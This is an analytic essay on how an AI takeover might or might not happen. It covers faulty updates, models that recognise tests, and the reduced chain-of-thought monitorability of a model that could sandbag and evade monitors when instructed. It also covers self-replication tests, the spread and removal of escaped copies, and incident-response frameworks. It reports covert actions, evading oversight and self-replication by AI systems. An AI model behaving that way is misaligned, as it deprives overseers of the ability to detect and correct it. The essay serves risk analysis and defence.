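Systems with no hidden aims can also fail together if a single cause disables them all, which is called a common-cause failure. Even a small shared weakness can undo most of the benefit of backups. Suppose a plant has three safety devices, each with a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. If a tenth of each device's failures come from a cause that disables all three, they fail together about one time in a thousand. Adding a fourth device with the same weakness would hardly help.

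On 19 July 2024, for example, the security company CrowdStrike sent a new configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The file made Falcon look for a 21st input value where only 20 existed, and because Falcon works deep inside Windows, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had reached about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines, hospitals and banks relied on many of them, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

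Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers. Many crashed again when restarted, before they could download a correction, so technicians had to fix them by hand. The company had lost the ability to correct those machines remotely before it could respond. But the damage was still largely recoverable because people could reach the machines in person, and most were working again within a week.

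Yudkowsky describes a similar failure that nobody could repair. In November 1982 NASA sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars an update to help preserve its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna, so the lander could no longer receive the updates engineers would have used to correct the mistake. Unlike CrowdStrike's customers, NASA had no second way to reach its machine, and it never regained contact.

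An update to a widely used AI model could resemble the CrowdStrike outage in some ways but not others:

| | CrowdStrike outage | Faulty update to an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared component | Security software | Model weights |
| Spread | To all online customers in a short time | To all customers at once, unless the developer releases it in stages |
| Effect of the fault | The computer stops | Agents may keep working and make harmful changes |
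| Repair | By hand, machine by machine | The developer restores the old weights, but cannot do so for downloaded copies |
| Remaining damage | Delays and lost business | Anything the agents did before the repair |

Repairing the AI model could be quicker, since the developer runs many copies on computers it can reach. But unlike a crashed computer, a faulty agent might continue to do harm by sending payments, deleting records or changing other software. If the fault also affected the monitoring or the means of restoring the old version, the case would be more like Viking 1.

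Staged releases are a strong defence against ordinary faults. If CrowdStrike had sent the faulty file to 1% of customers first, it would probably have seen the crashes and stopped. It adopted staged releases for such files after the outage. Staging works for these faults because the file crashes the first computers that receive it just as it would crash the rest. It would work much less well against a treacherous turn, because a system waiting for a better opportunity would behave well in the first 1% of cases.

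### Models that recognise tests

If a system can tell that it is being tested, its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to how it would behave elsewhere. Christiano said in his 2026 Hinton Lectures that this is already happening, and that systems can become aware of being tested and adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

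In experiments published in September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information that a user ought to have. In situations designed to tempt the models, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% before the training to 0.4% after it. However, the trained models also remarked more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, they found that thinking about tests made covert actions rarer and removing such thoughts made them more common. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising tests rather than becoming more trustworthy.

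A calculation shows how much a model's ability to recognise tests can weaken the evidence from passing them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is secretly misaligned. Each test has a 5% chance of exposing a misaligned model, and an aligned model always passes. After the model passes 50 independent tests, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 0.8%. Now suppose that a misaligned model would recognise nine out of ten tests and always behave well in those. Only five of the 50 tests are then informative, and the chance falls only to about 8%. If a misaligned model would recognise every test, the chance would stay at 10%, however many tests developers ran.

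But behaving better in tests is not evidence of a plan to take over. Restaurant staff also clean more carefully when they expect an inspector. A model may behave differently because training rewarded it for satisfying evaluators, or because an artificial situation calls for a different response. The experiments used conditions chosen to produce covert actions, so the 13% is not an estimate of how often o3 acted covertly in ordinary use. A treacherous turn would also require aims that persist from one task to the next, which the experiments did not show the models had.

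### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Developers can look for hidden aims by reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. This could reveal a plan even if the model had always behaved well, but only if the text reflects what the model is actually doing.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. In adversarial tests, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. The model's safety card called the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans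 Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

These results mostly concern what Astra can do when told to evade monitoring, and they do not show that it does so unprompted. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hid messages inside ordinary-looking text, and took this to suggest that it could evade the monitors mainly on tasks needing less reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring, but researchers can only find the kinds of hidden messages they know how to look for.

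OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. Given the monitoring results, this could mean either that Astra misbehaved less or that the monitors missed more. A model can leave a thought out of the record more easily than an action, so if the monitors also checked what Astra did, at least some of the improvement is probably real.

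Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same network layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work before it writes anything down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed less by Astra itself than by the precedent, fearing that other companies would take the design further until people could not follow the models' reasoning at all. Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought readable.

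If other companies follow, developers will lose one of the few warnings that do not depend on a system making a mistake. That would make a treacherous turn harder to detect but no more likely to begin, and it would not affect whether different companies' systems turn together.

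## Checking whether AI systems could put themselves beyond human power to stop them

A misaligned system that hid its aims perfectly would still run on computers that people own. If its operators could switch those computers off as soon as it acted, a treacherous turn would cause damage but not a lasting loss of control. For a takeover to last, the AI systems would have to survive attempts to shut them down and have enough power to keep people from undoing the result later.

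Anyone checking this has to decide what counts as a successful shutdown. A sensible test is whether people could remove so many copies that the rest could do little harm. Deleting every copy is too strict a standard, since old computer worms still turn up years after they stopped mattering. Whether people could remove enough copies depends on the model, because one that fills a rack of specialised chips is much easier to find than one that fits on a laptop.

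### What a copy needs to keep running

A running copy of an AI model needs the model's weights, computers powerful enough to run them, money or another way to keep using those computers, and time before anyone removes it. Large commercial models and small open ones differ on all four.

| | Largest commercial models | Small open models |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer guards them | Anyone can download them |
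| Computing power | Servers full of specialised chips | One good computer |
| Money | Large, regular bills | Little |
| Time | Operators can cut off known sites quickly | Defenders have to find scattered machines |

Few places can run the largest models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out more than half of the world's cloud computing, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, the computer scientist John Thickstun points out that these chips are scarce and that governments restrict their export. He thinks AI agents would need human help to get many more of them.

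They would also be expensive to use. If one copy needed a server that rents for $20 an hour, running it for a year would cost about $175,000, and a thousand copies would cost $175 million. Someone would have to pay that bill, knowingly or not. Ordinary botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers under one controller, cost little to run, but an AI swarm needs a model and the computing power to run it. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, who calls this dependence a "leash". The provider of a commercial model can watch the activity and cut it off, and attackers who use an open model still have to pay for computing.

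Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, doubts that human control over AI would hold. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), he describes a system that moves to hardware outside its developer's control. The system might pay for the hardware, or the people paying might not know it was there. The developer could then no longer unplug it, and the company that owned the hardware could do so only if it discovered the system.

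A misaligned system might not need to leave its developer's data centres, which already hold the weights and the right chips and run thousands of legitimate jobs at any moment. Concentrating computing there makes shutdown easier only if the staff can tell which jobs to stop or are willing to stop all of them. Stopping all of them is crude but very reliable. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* lists what AI depends on, including electricity, cooling, chips, networks and technicians, and argues that in most scenarios interrupting one of these stops the machine.

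Most of these limits don't apply to small models. A model whose weights consist of 30 billion numbers, called parameters, takes up about 60 gigabytes at two bytes each. An ordinary connection of 100 megabits a second could transfer it in about 80 minutes. A model with a trillion parameters would take nearly two days to transfer, and few people own a machine that could run it.

At any given time, then, the models that would be hardest to remove are among the least capable. A small model released in two years might match a large model of today, but defenders would by then have better large models. The danger is greatest if some fixed level of ability is enough to evade removal, however good the defenders become.

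### The race between spread and removal

Let *N* be the number of running copies, *g* the rate at which each copy produces new ones, and *d* the rate at which people remove them. Then

dN/dt = (g − d)N

The number of footholds grows exponentially if *g* is larger than *d* and shrinks if it is smaller. If the number doubles every two days, one foothold becomes two by day two, 16 by day eight and 32,768 by day 30. A small team could clean 16 machines by hand, but three weeks later it would need a different method.

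Suppose *g* is about 0.35 a day, which produces that doubling time when nobody removes anything. The outcome then depends on how long an average copy lasts:

| Average time before removal | What happens to the number of copies | Average number on day 30, starting from one |
|---|---|---|
| Never removed | Doubles every two days | 32,768 |
| 5.8 days | Doubles every four days | 181 |
| 2.9 days | Stays level | 1 |
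| 1.9 days | Halves every four days | Less than 0.01 |

Defenders are losing if they take 5.8 days per copy but winning if they take 1.9 days, even if the AI system itself doesn't change.

Luck also matters while there are few copies. If copies spread and disappear at random, and people remove them half as fast as they spread, an AI that starts with one copy has an even chance of dying out, while one that starts with ten separate copies has only about a one in a thousand chance. Removing the first few copies therefore helps far more than removing the same number later.

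Exponential growth stops when suitable machines run out. If there are *K* of them, the equation becomes

dN/dt = gN(1 − N/K) − dN

and the number of copies settles at K(1 − d/g). With *d* at half of *g*, the copies end up on half of all suitable machines. For a model that needs a specialised server, *K* is fairly small and the owners know where the servers are. For a model that runs on household devices, *K* could be many millions, and most owners would have no idea how to check.

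In January 2003, a worm called SQL Slammer at first spread much faster than people could remove it. The number of infected computers initially doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had reached most of the machines it could infect. Restarting a computer removed the worm, but the computer could catch it again until someone fixed the flaw that let it in. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, recalls that the investment bank where he worked cut itself off from the internet for a week while his team fixed the flaw.

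The bank's response was costly, but it worked because disconnecting lowered *g* to almost zero inside the bank and gave the staff time to raise *d*. Slammer was only 376 bytes. A 30-billion-parameter model is more than 100 million times larger and could not spread nearly as fast. But Slammer exploited a single flaw and could not look for another after people fixed it.

Organisations fix flaws slowly. Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* cites a study in which companies fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and reports that many organisations take 30 to 60 days to fix critical ones. At a doubling every two days, 30 days allows 15 doublings. The editorial is still cautiously optimistic, because defenders are using AI too. Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected companies and researchers access to a specialised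 model, found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. Google's analysts found that hackers had exploited only about 0.2% of the vulnerabilities found in the first half of the year. However, finding flaws lowers *g* only once somebody installs the fixes.

### What self-replication tests have found

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a set of self-replication tests called RepliBench. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, cover obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, starting a copy on other computers, and keeping that copy running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the groups, and in nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models did worst at passing identity checks and at setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that none of the five posed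 a credible threat of replicating by itself.

Those scores measured whether a model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds 7% of the time has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Outside a test, nine failures might alert someone.

In a December 2025 report, AISI found that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. It added that attempts would probably fail in real conditions, and that it had not seen models try to replicate spontaneously. The tests therefore measure whether a model can carry out parts of self-replication when a researcher asks it to.

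In Anthropic's October 2026 experiments, models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already do many of the separate tasks involved in replicating themselves, but they struggled to complete the whole process reliably, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). The company demonstrated replication across a simplified test network and suggested that such models could collect enough computing power from cheap internet-connected devices. It said small models might be able to replicate by themselves by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and warned that such a replicator would have no central point that people could shut off.

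AI systems that can do the separate parts of copying themselves could abruptly become able to do the whole task. Suppose that making a new copy takes four stages, that a model succeeds at each one 80% of the time, and that each copy gets two attempts before someone removes it. An attempt succeeds at all four stages 41% of the time, so each copy leaves 0.82 successors on average, and the copies die out. If the success rate at each stage rises only to 85%, each copy leaves an average of 1.04 successors, and the number of copies grows. Defenders could push the average back below one by removing copies slightly sooner.

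Controlled tests leave out much of what would determine whether an AI system could put itself beyond human power to stop it. A simplified network has few people watching it, no internet provider that blocks suspicious traffic, and no owner who unplugs a slow device. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that running a small model on cheap TVs "does not a security crisis make", and called Anthropic's post an interesting technical paper with some vendor exaggeration. In the same Geo News report, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought it reasonable to consider the possibility but did not want people to read it as a prediction.

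### Amodei's warning of an internet takeover

The October experiments expanded on a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who published an essay on 12 September 2026 urging the AI industry to slow down. He worried that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*. He thought such a swarm could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and more later if AI grew more powerful without guardrails. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026), he wrote that an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

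The warning is about what a swarm could do by some point between March and September 2027, so a year without a takeover would not refute it. It is also hard to test because, as Sabin notes, Amodei gave few details of how a takeover would happen. He appeared to be extrapolating from the agents that broke into Hugging Face while running with their safety classifiers switched off. Numa Dhamani, who leads machine learning at the security company iVerify, considers taking over the whole internet nearly impossible and asks what "take over" would mean in practice.

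Martin disputed warnings of this kind in an August article for The Economist, before Amodei issued his. *Is AI becoming feral?*, by Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez, quotes him as writing that "fears of AI-induced cyber-Armageddon are overdone". A Mint article with nearly the same title, *Fears of AI-induced armageddon are overdone*, recalls the seven hackers who told a US Senate committee in 1998 that any one of them could make the internet unusable in 30 minutes. In 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbour", but neither disaster happened.

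This record is some evidence about what to expect. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace puts the chance of an event in the coming year at 1/(n + 2) after *n* years without one. For the 28 years since the Senate hearing, that gives about 3%. But the rule assumes that next year will resemble the earlier ones, and Amodei claims it won't.

Martin (2025) observes in *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?* that societies do not usually leave human safety entirely to computers. When Britain's air traffic control system failed in August 2023, airlines cancelled flights across the country, but every plane in the air landed safely using backup communications and manual flying. Railway signals should stop trains when they fail. Healthcare is the main exception, because a network failure can delay operations that patients need to survive.

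He also points out that the most damaging cyberattacks took years of preparation, so only a few skilled organisations could carry them out, and these tended to weigh the consequences. His last reason is that defenders can usually use the same advanced code as attackers. Computer Weekly's *Ciaran Martin* (2025) reports that he thinks AI calls both reasons into question, and that he worries most about powerful tools reaching new actors. His case therefore rests mainly on keeping safety separate from computers. A society that let its pilots forget how to fly by hand would lose that protection through the kind of slow dependence that the gradual hypothesis describes.

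Several experts make a similar argument about the internet itself. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told CBS News that the internet has no central switch and its millions of routers come from different manufacturers and run different operating systems. But many of the services that run on it are much less varied. The programming language PHP, in which researchers found serious flaws in August 2026, is used by roughly 70% of websites, according to Bloomberg Opinion. Rahul Madduluri, whose company Doppel works on cybersecurity, thinks AI agents could have a global impact by compromising a few widely used software providers.

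For the reason Misra gives, control of the entire internet is very unlikely, but a disaster does not require it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, worries more about an industrial accident caused by an out-of-control AI system. NotPetya and WannaCry, two outbreaks of malicious software in 2017, together did over $10 billion of damage without any AI. An attack ten times as costly would reach the lower end of what Amodei fears, but people would still control their governments, their armies and most of their computers.

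People who expect an AI takeover may see one where there is none. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a contact's belief that superintelligence could be responsible, although he was 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators and the companies traced the outages to a router installation, a software bug and a lack of network capacity.

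### From control of computers to decisive strategic advantage

Copies of an AI system that nobody could delete would be only a permanent nuisance unless they could also get people to do what they wanted or stop people from resisting. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* explains Bostrom's term as a situation in which humans cannot prevent an AI system from doing as it wishes. The system would have to be able to defeat all its rivals together, so one that could defeat any single country but not a coalition of them would not have this advantage.

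An AI system could be capable of great harm without being beyond human power to stop. For example, a system might be able to shut down a continent's electricity, but people would still defeat it eventually if they could restore the supply and destroy the system's computers.

AI systems might not need to be superintelligent to become impossible for people to stop. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and could then defeat humanity if they coordinated. The 100 million copies in the earlier calculation about AI research would be a larger workforce than most countries have. But they would fill many data centres, and would depend on people to supply the electricity and replace broken parts, at least until robots could do so.

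How easy a takeover would be also affects whether a system would try. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* suggests that classic arguments for AI risk assume systems so powerful that they could take over very easily and in many ways. Such systems would have little reason to hesitate. If systems had only one or two uncertain routes to takeover, the earlier trade-off between acting and complying would matter much more, and many might cooperate.

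### Cotra on dependence on one company

Ajeya Cotra's *Could a company overpower nations*, published in Planned Obsolescence, describes how a decisive advantage could arise without a war. She argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Developers already rely on it to find and fix software flaws fast enough. Auditors may need it to detect subtle fraud, and police may need it to stop killings by drone. Eventually every country's military would depend on AI to defend against other countries' AI-run militaries.

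Such a world could fail in two ways. In the first, the AI systems are misaligned. Companies would probably train them in broadly similar ways, so the systems that run the American and Chinese militaries might both have aims their governments did not intend. They could then cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their aims differed from each other's.

In the other, the AI does exactly what its developer wants, and the developer becomes too powerful. Today's leading companies are only a few months apart. If capability doubles every four months, a company with a three-month lead has a model about 1.7 times as capable as its rival's. If AI sped up research until capability doubled every half month, the same lead would equal six doublings, making the model 64 times as capable. Every other system might then be useless for defence against it, and law enforcement and the military would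 have to rely on that one company. If the company had trained its AI to obey the chief executive, Cotra writes, the government would in effect be full of foreign double agents. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and develop weapons that threatened the US military.

If a chief executive used obedient AI to seize power, most people would lose control of their government, but at least one person would still control the AI. This should be judged as a coup rather than an AI takeover. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* examines this danger and argues that heads of state and military officials could also attempt such a coup, even in established democracies. It also considers AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect. The governments affected would find such a system about as hard to overrule as a misaligned one.

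Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This would help against a single company, but less against misalignment if all the providers train their models the same way. Cotra argues that keeping several companies level with each other would also tighten the race and leave less time for safety work. She would instead require companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Someone outside the company would have to verify both.

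Cotra's argument explains why people might hand over so much power, but its two halves are in some tension. A company gains an overwhelming lead only if AI progress becomes very fast. Armies and police forces would depend on its AI only after buying it, installing it and retiring the alternatives, and if the fast period lasted a few months, it would probably end before they finished. Dependence is more likely to build up over years of ordinary progress, but then the lead might be small and several suppliers might share the work. The company that keeps its AI to itself doesn't have to wait for armies and police forces to adopt it, but it does have to manufacture its own weapons.

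### Steckler's reply

Jake Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, doubts that the military would become so dependent. In Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, he takes escaped agents seriously but does not see them as the first step towards AI overthrowing governments by force. He lists three ways in which AI systems could obtain what he calls hard power:

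- They could take over existing weapons, most likely drones and other AI-enabled systems that the military had built and handed over to AI.
- They could manufacture weapons of their own, in factories that they built or took over, or by persuading people to make them.
- They could get armed forces to stand down by threatening or persuading their leaders, perhaps after gaining control of something as dangerous as a nuclear arsenal.

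Steckler argues against the first on the grounds that most equipment is out of reach. The US military has over two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad. Its aircraft, tanks and ships are generally guarded, offline and operated by human crews. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms, and agents that controlled the whole internet and the power grid could have disabled virtually none of it. Most of today's "AI-enabled" drones have human pilots and use narrow AI, and even those that fly themselves need someone to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

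AI could not seize this arsenal until the military had replaced much of it with technology that does not yet exist, and the military replaces equipment slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The system that controls US nuclear weapons used eight-inch floppy disks, a technology from the 1970s, until 2019.

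These examples are good evidence about peacetime, when there was little need to hurry. Armies adapt faster when they are losing. Ukraine's forces used relatively few small drones in early 2022 but enormous numbers two years later. If a rival's AI-run forces began winning battles, the US military might give AI much more authority within a few years, but the change would probably still take years rather than weeks.

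Manufacturing new weapons would also take time. Factories need buildings, machine tools, raw materials and power, and somebody would probably ask who had ordered these supplies. Steckler thinks the world would become more alert to AI risks while these bottlenecks lasted.

The route through threats and persuasion is harder to dismiss on the same grounds. A general can order a surrender without new equipment, and the crew of a tank with no internet connection still obeys orders. Officers could refuse a suspicious order, and commanders can check that it is genuine, but these safeguards depend on human judgement and neither takes years to get past.

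Steckler accepts that a superintelligence might overcome any one of the obstacles, but argues that it is unlikely to overcome all of them because the odds compound. How quickly they compound depends on whether the obstacles are independent. If there are five independent obstacles, each with an even chance of stopping a takeover, all five fail only 3% of the time. Now suppose there is an even chance that AI becomes overwhelmingly capable. If it does, it gets past each obstacle 90% of the time, and if it doesn't, 10% of the time. Each obstacle still has an even chance overall of stopping a takeover, but all five now fail about 30% of the time. People may therefore agree on the odds for each obstacle and still disagree on the odds that all of them fail, because they differ on how far one cause could defeat them all.

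### RAND's study of extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, examines whether AI could kill everyone, which would be even harder than a takeover. It considers nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate warming of the planet. The researchers could not show that AI would definitely be able to cause extinction in any of these three ways, but they could not rule out any of them either.

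The size and spread of the human population help protect it from extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, many of them in remote places. Nuclear war would probably also leave survivors. Heating the planet enough to kill everyone would require making powerful greenhouse gases on an industrial scale, which would be hard to hide.

Vermeer and his colleagues identify four things that an AI system would need to do to cause extinction: have that aim, gain control of key physical systems, persuade people to help it or deceive them about what it was doing, and keep running without human maintenance. The first requirement greatly narrows the danger, because a system that only wanted to stay in charge would not need to kill everyone. The last requirement would also matter in a takeover, because a system that could not replace its chips when they failed after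 a few years would either need people or have a limited time in power.

The study suggests that the most extreme version of sudden loss, in which humanity dies within days, would require far more than a successful cyberattack. It is not evidence that people could recover control, because billions could survive under a system that they had no means of removing.

### Obstacles that block a takeover and obstacles that delay it

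An obstacle that delays a takeover by three years rules out a sudden loss of control by that route if institutions can see what is happening and need one year to respond, though the takeover would still be possible.

| Obstacle | Blocks or delays? | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The largest models need data centres | Blocks, while people can find and cut off the right ones | Smaller models with the same abilities, or staff who cannot tell which jobs to stop |
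| The internet has many different parts | Delays, and makes complete control very unlikely | Software and suppliers that most services share |
| Weapons are offline and need crews | Blocks seizure by computer alone | New weapons that run without crews |
| Armies change slowly | Delays | A war, or fear of losing one |
| Weapons need factories | Delays | Automated factories already in use |
| Computers need human maintenance | Blocks lasting rule without human help | Robots that can run the whole supply chain |

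Today's obstacles to an AI takeover all depend on arrangements that people could change, though most of the changes would take years. A takeover that began with today's armies, factories and power stations would therefore probably be slow enough to interrupt, unless AI systems could coerce or persuade the people who run them. Under these conditions, Amodei's swarm could do enormous damage but would not be able to rule.

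Delay offers much less protection if people use that time to remove the obstacles themselves. If a military spent ten years replacing its crewed aircraft with AI-flown ones, it could lose the whole fleet in an afternoon to a faulty update, as with the food deliveries in the earlier example. The military could prevent this by keeping enough crewed aircraft to defeat the automated ones, but it would have to pay for two air forces, one of them worse than the other.

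## Checking whether institutions could notice and act in time

Slow armies and scarce chips give people time, but the time helps only if somebody notices the danger and acts. The fifth condition for a sudden takeover is that institutions respond too slowly to interrupt it. This condition matters for accidents too, since a faulty update does little lasting harm if people reverse it within an hour.

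Anyone checking this condition has to choose which institution's response time to measure. A developer can end its own runs in minutes, while a government that first has to find out which developer is involved may need weeks. Response time should be measured from when the trouble begins, even if nobody has noticed it yet, to when people have halted further harm. It should not include repairs, which can go on for years after people have regained control.

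### The four stages of a response

If each stage has to wait for the one before, the response time is a simple sum:

T = T(detection) + T(attribution) + T(decision) + T(execution)

| Stage | Who acts | What they need | What delays them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Developers, customers, cloud providers, outside researchers | Records of what agents do, and someone who checks them | Agents that hide their actions, harm that looks like ordinary traffic |
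| Attribution | The developer's engineers, security firms, government specialists | Records from several companies, a way to tell one model's agents from another's | Companies that keep records to themselves, several plausible causes |
| Decision | Executives, regulators, ministers | Legal authority, an estimate of what a shutdown would cost | Unclear responsibility, fear of overreacting |
| Execution | Engineers, cloud providers, network operators | Off switches that work, a list of where the system runs | Copies abroad, services that cannot stop safely |

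Outsiders sometimes notice a problem before the company that caused it does. El Cronista's *UN* reports that independent researchers, not the AI companies, discovered the 2026 breaches of Australia's public healthcare system. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said after the summer's incidents that detecting problems once they have happened will not be enough, and that AI systems need real-time oversight and clear plans for the unexpected.

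Attribution means finding out which system is responsible and why. An engineer who finds a thousand files deleted cannot tell from the files whether an agent malfunctioned, obeyed a criminal or pursued an aim of its own, and each cause calls for a different response. Sometimes AI had nothing to do with it, as with the outages of November 2026 that a US cabinet secretary thought might have been caused by a superintelligence.

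The person who understands the problem often lacks the authority to deal with it. An engineer on night duty can probably stop a test run, but might have to wake several executives before switching off a product that hospitals use. Carrying out the decision can then take longer than noticing the problem and deciding what to do, as it did in the CrowdStrike outage, when people had to repair computers by hand.

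### Where preparation falls short

RAND's 2025 study of emergency preparedness found weaknesses at every stage. Governments and developers have no shared framework for analysing a loss of control, and they disagree about which capabilities could lead to one, how safeguards would affect those capabilities, and which warning signs are most useful. Detection relies mainly on tests before release and on developers monitoring their own models, and independent evaluators check little of this work. People can also modify and run openly published models without a developer monitoring them.

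Developers' safety frameworks also differ on when to escalate a problem, so if two companies saw the same behaviour, only one might alert anyone. RAND considers firewalls and malware detection essential for containment but possibly insufficient, and warns that containment might fail if an AI system had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. Late detection can therefore make the later stages of a response harder, as well as leaving less time for them.

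RAND recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It also recommends that governments track computing resources and consider mandatory incident reporting, and that developers write and rehearse escalation protocols. Some reporting duties now exist, but plans for responding to reports are less advanced. According to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026), the British government was still working out in October how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, although its AI Security Institute was founded in 2023.

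### Warning levels borrowed from intelligence agencies

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes tracking the danger of losing control over AI the way intelligence agencies track the danger of an attack. In this method, an indicator is something that would signal a threat, and an indication is a documented case of it. For example, troops massing at a border are an indicator of invasion, and a satellite photograph of them is an indication.

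Their seven indicators for AI are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and drift, in which a system gradually becomes less aligned during use. Tkeshelashvili and her colleagues found at least one documented case of each. They then defined levels of warning:

| Level | What analysts observe |
|---|---|
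| 0 | No indicators anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms compromised, corrections that fail, large-scale harm and few ways to contain it |

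Such a scale could save time by giving engineers and officials the same vocabulary. The Institute for Security and Technology, which published the report, ran two tabletop exercises and found that policymakers knew far less than specialists about what a loss of control could involve. Having to explain the basics to a minister during an incident would slow the response.

The levels suit a gradual loss better than a sudden one. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect control to erode gradually, and analysts need time to collect the incidents that separate level 2 from level 3. A treacherous turn could take the world from level 2 to level 5 in a day. Strategic concealment is also hard to use as a warning sign, since analysts see only the attempts that fail. And the levels shorten the decision stage only if officials have agreed beforehand what to do at each one, such as rehearsing a shutdown at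 level 3 and restricting the most capable agents at level 4.

### Circuit breakers for accidents, escalation for adversaries

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, the researcher Ross Gruetzemacher describes what people could do once they know they have a problem. He sorts responses into three classes by cost and gives separate measures for accidents and for AI systems that deliberately resist control.

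| Class | Scale | Accident | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One facility at most | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, human approval of important steps | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against them |
| 1 | Significant limits on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency limits on computing | Cutting networks, denying computing power, coordinated international action |
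| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

Escalation is deliberate, whereas circuit breakers act automatically and reset quickly. As in theories of nuclear crises, each step is more drastic than the last and requires approval from someone more senior. People keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher calls this final task threat neutralisation. If they lift the measures too early, an adversarial system could resume where it left off, having learned from its failure.

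It is therefore very important to identify correctly whether an adversary or an accident is the cause. Officials who mistake an adversary for an accident would reset the breaker and let the system continue. If they make the opposite mistake, they could keep a harmless system offline for weeks and hurt everyone who relied on it. Gruetzemacher admits that some cases would involve both, and he leaves detection and verification outside his framework, so it mainly helps officials decide on a response and carry it out.

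Gruetzemacher also expects gaps in the range of possible responses. An incident that spread beyond one data centre would probably involve many sites rather than two or three, so the next option after closing a single building could be disrupting a national network. Class 2 measures might affect billions of people by interrupting food, water and medical care. They require very high confidence that the threat is real, and Gruetzemacher concedes that people may be unable to reach it quickly.

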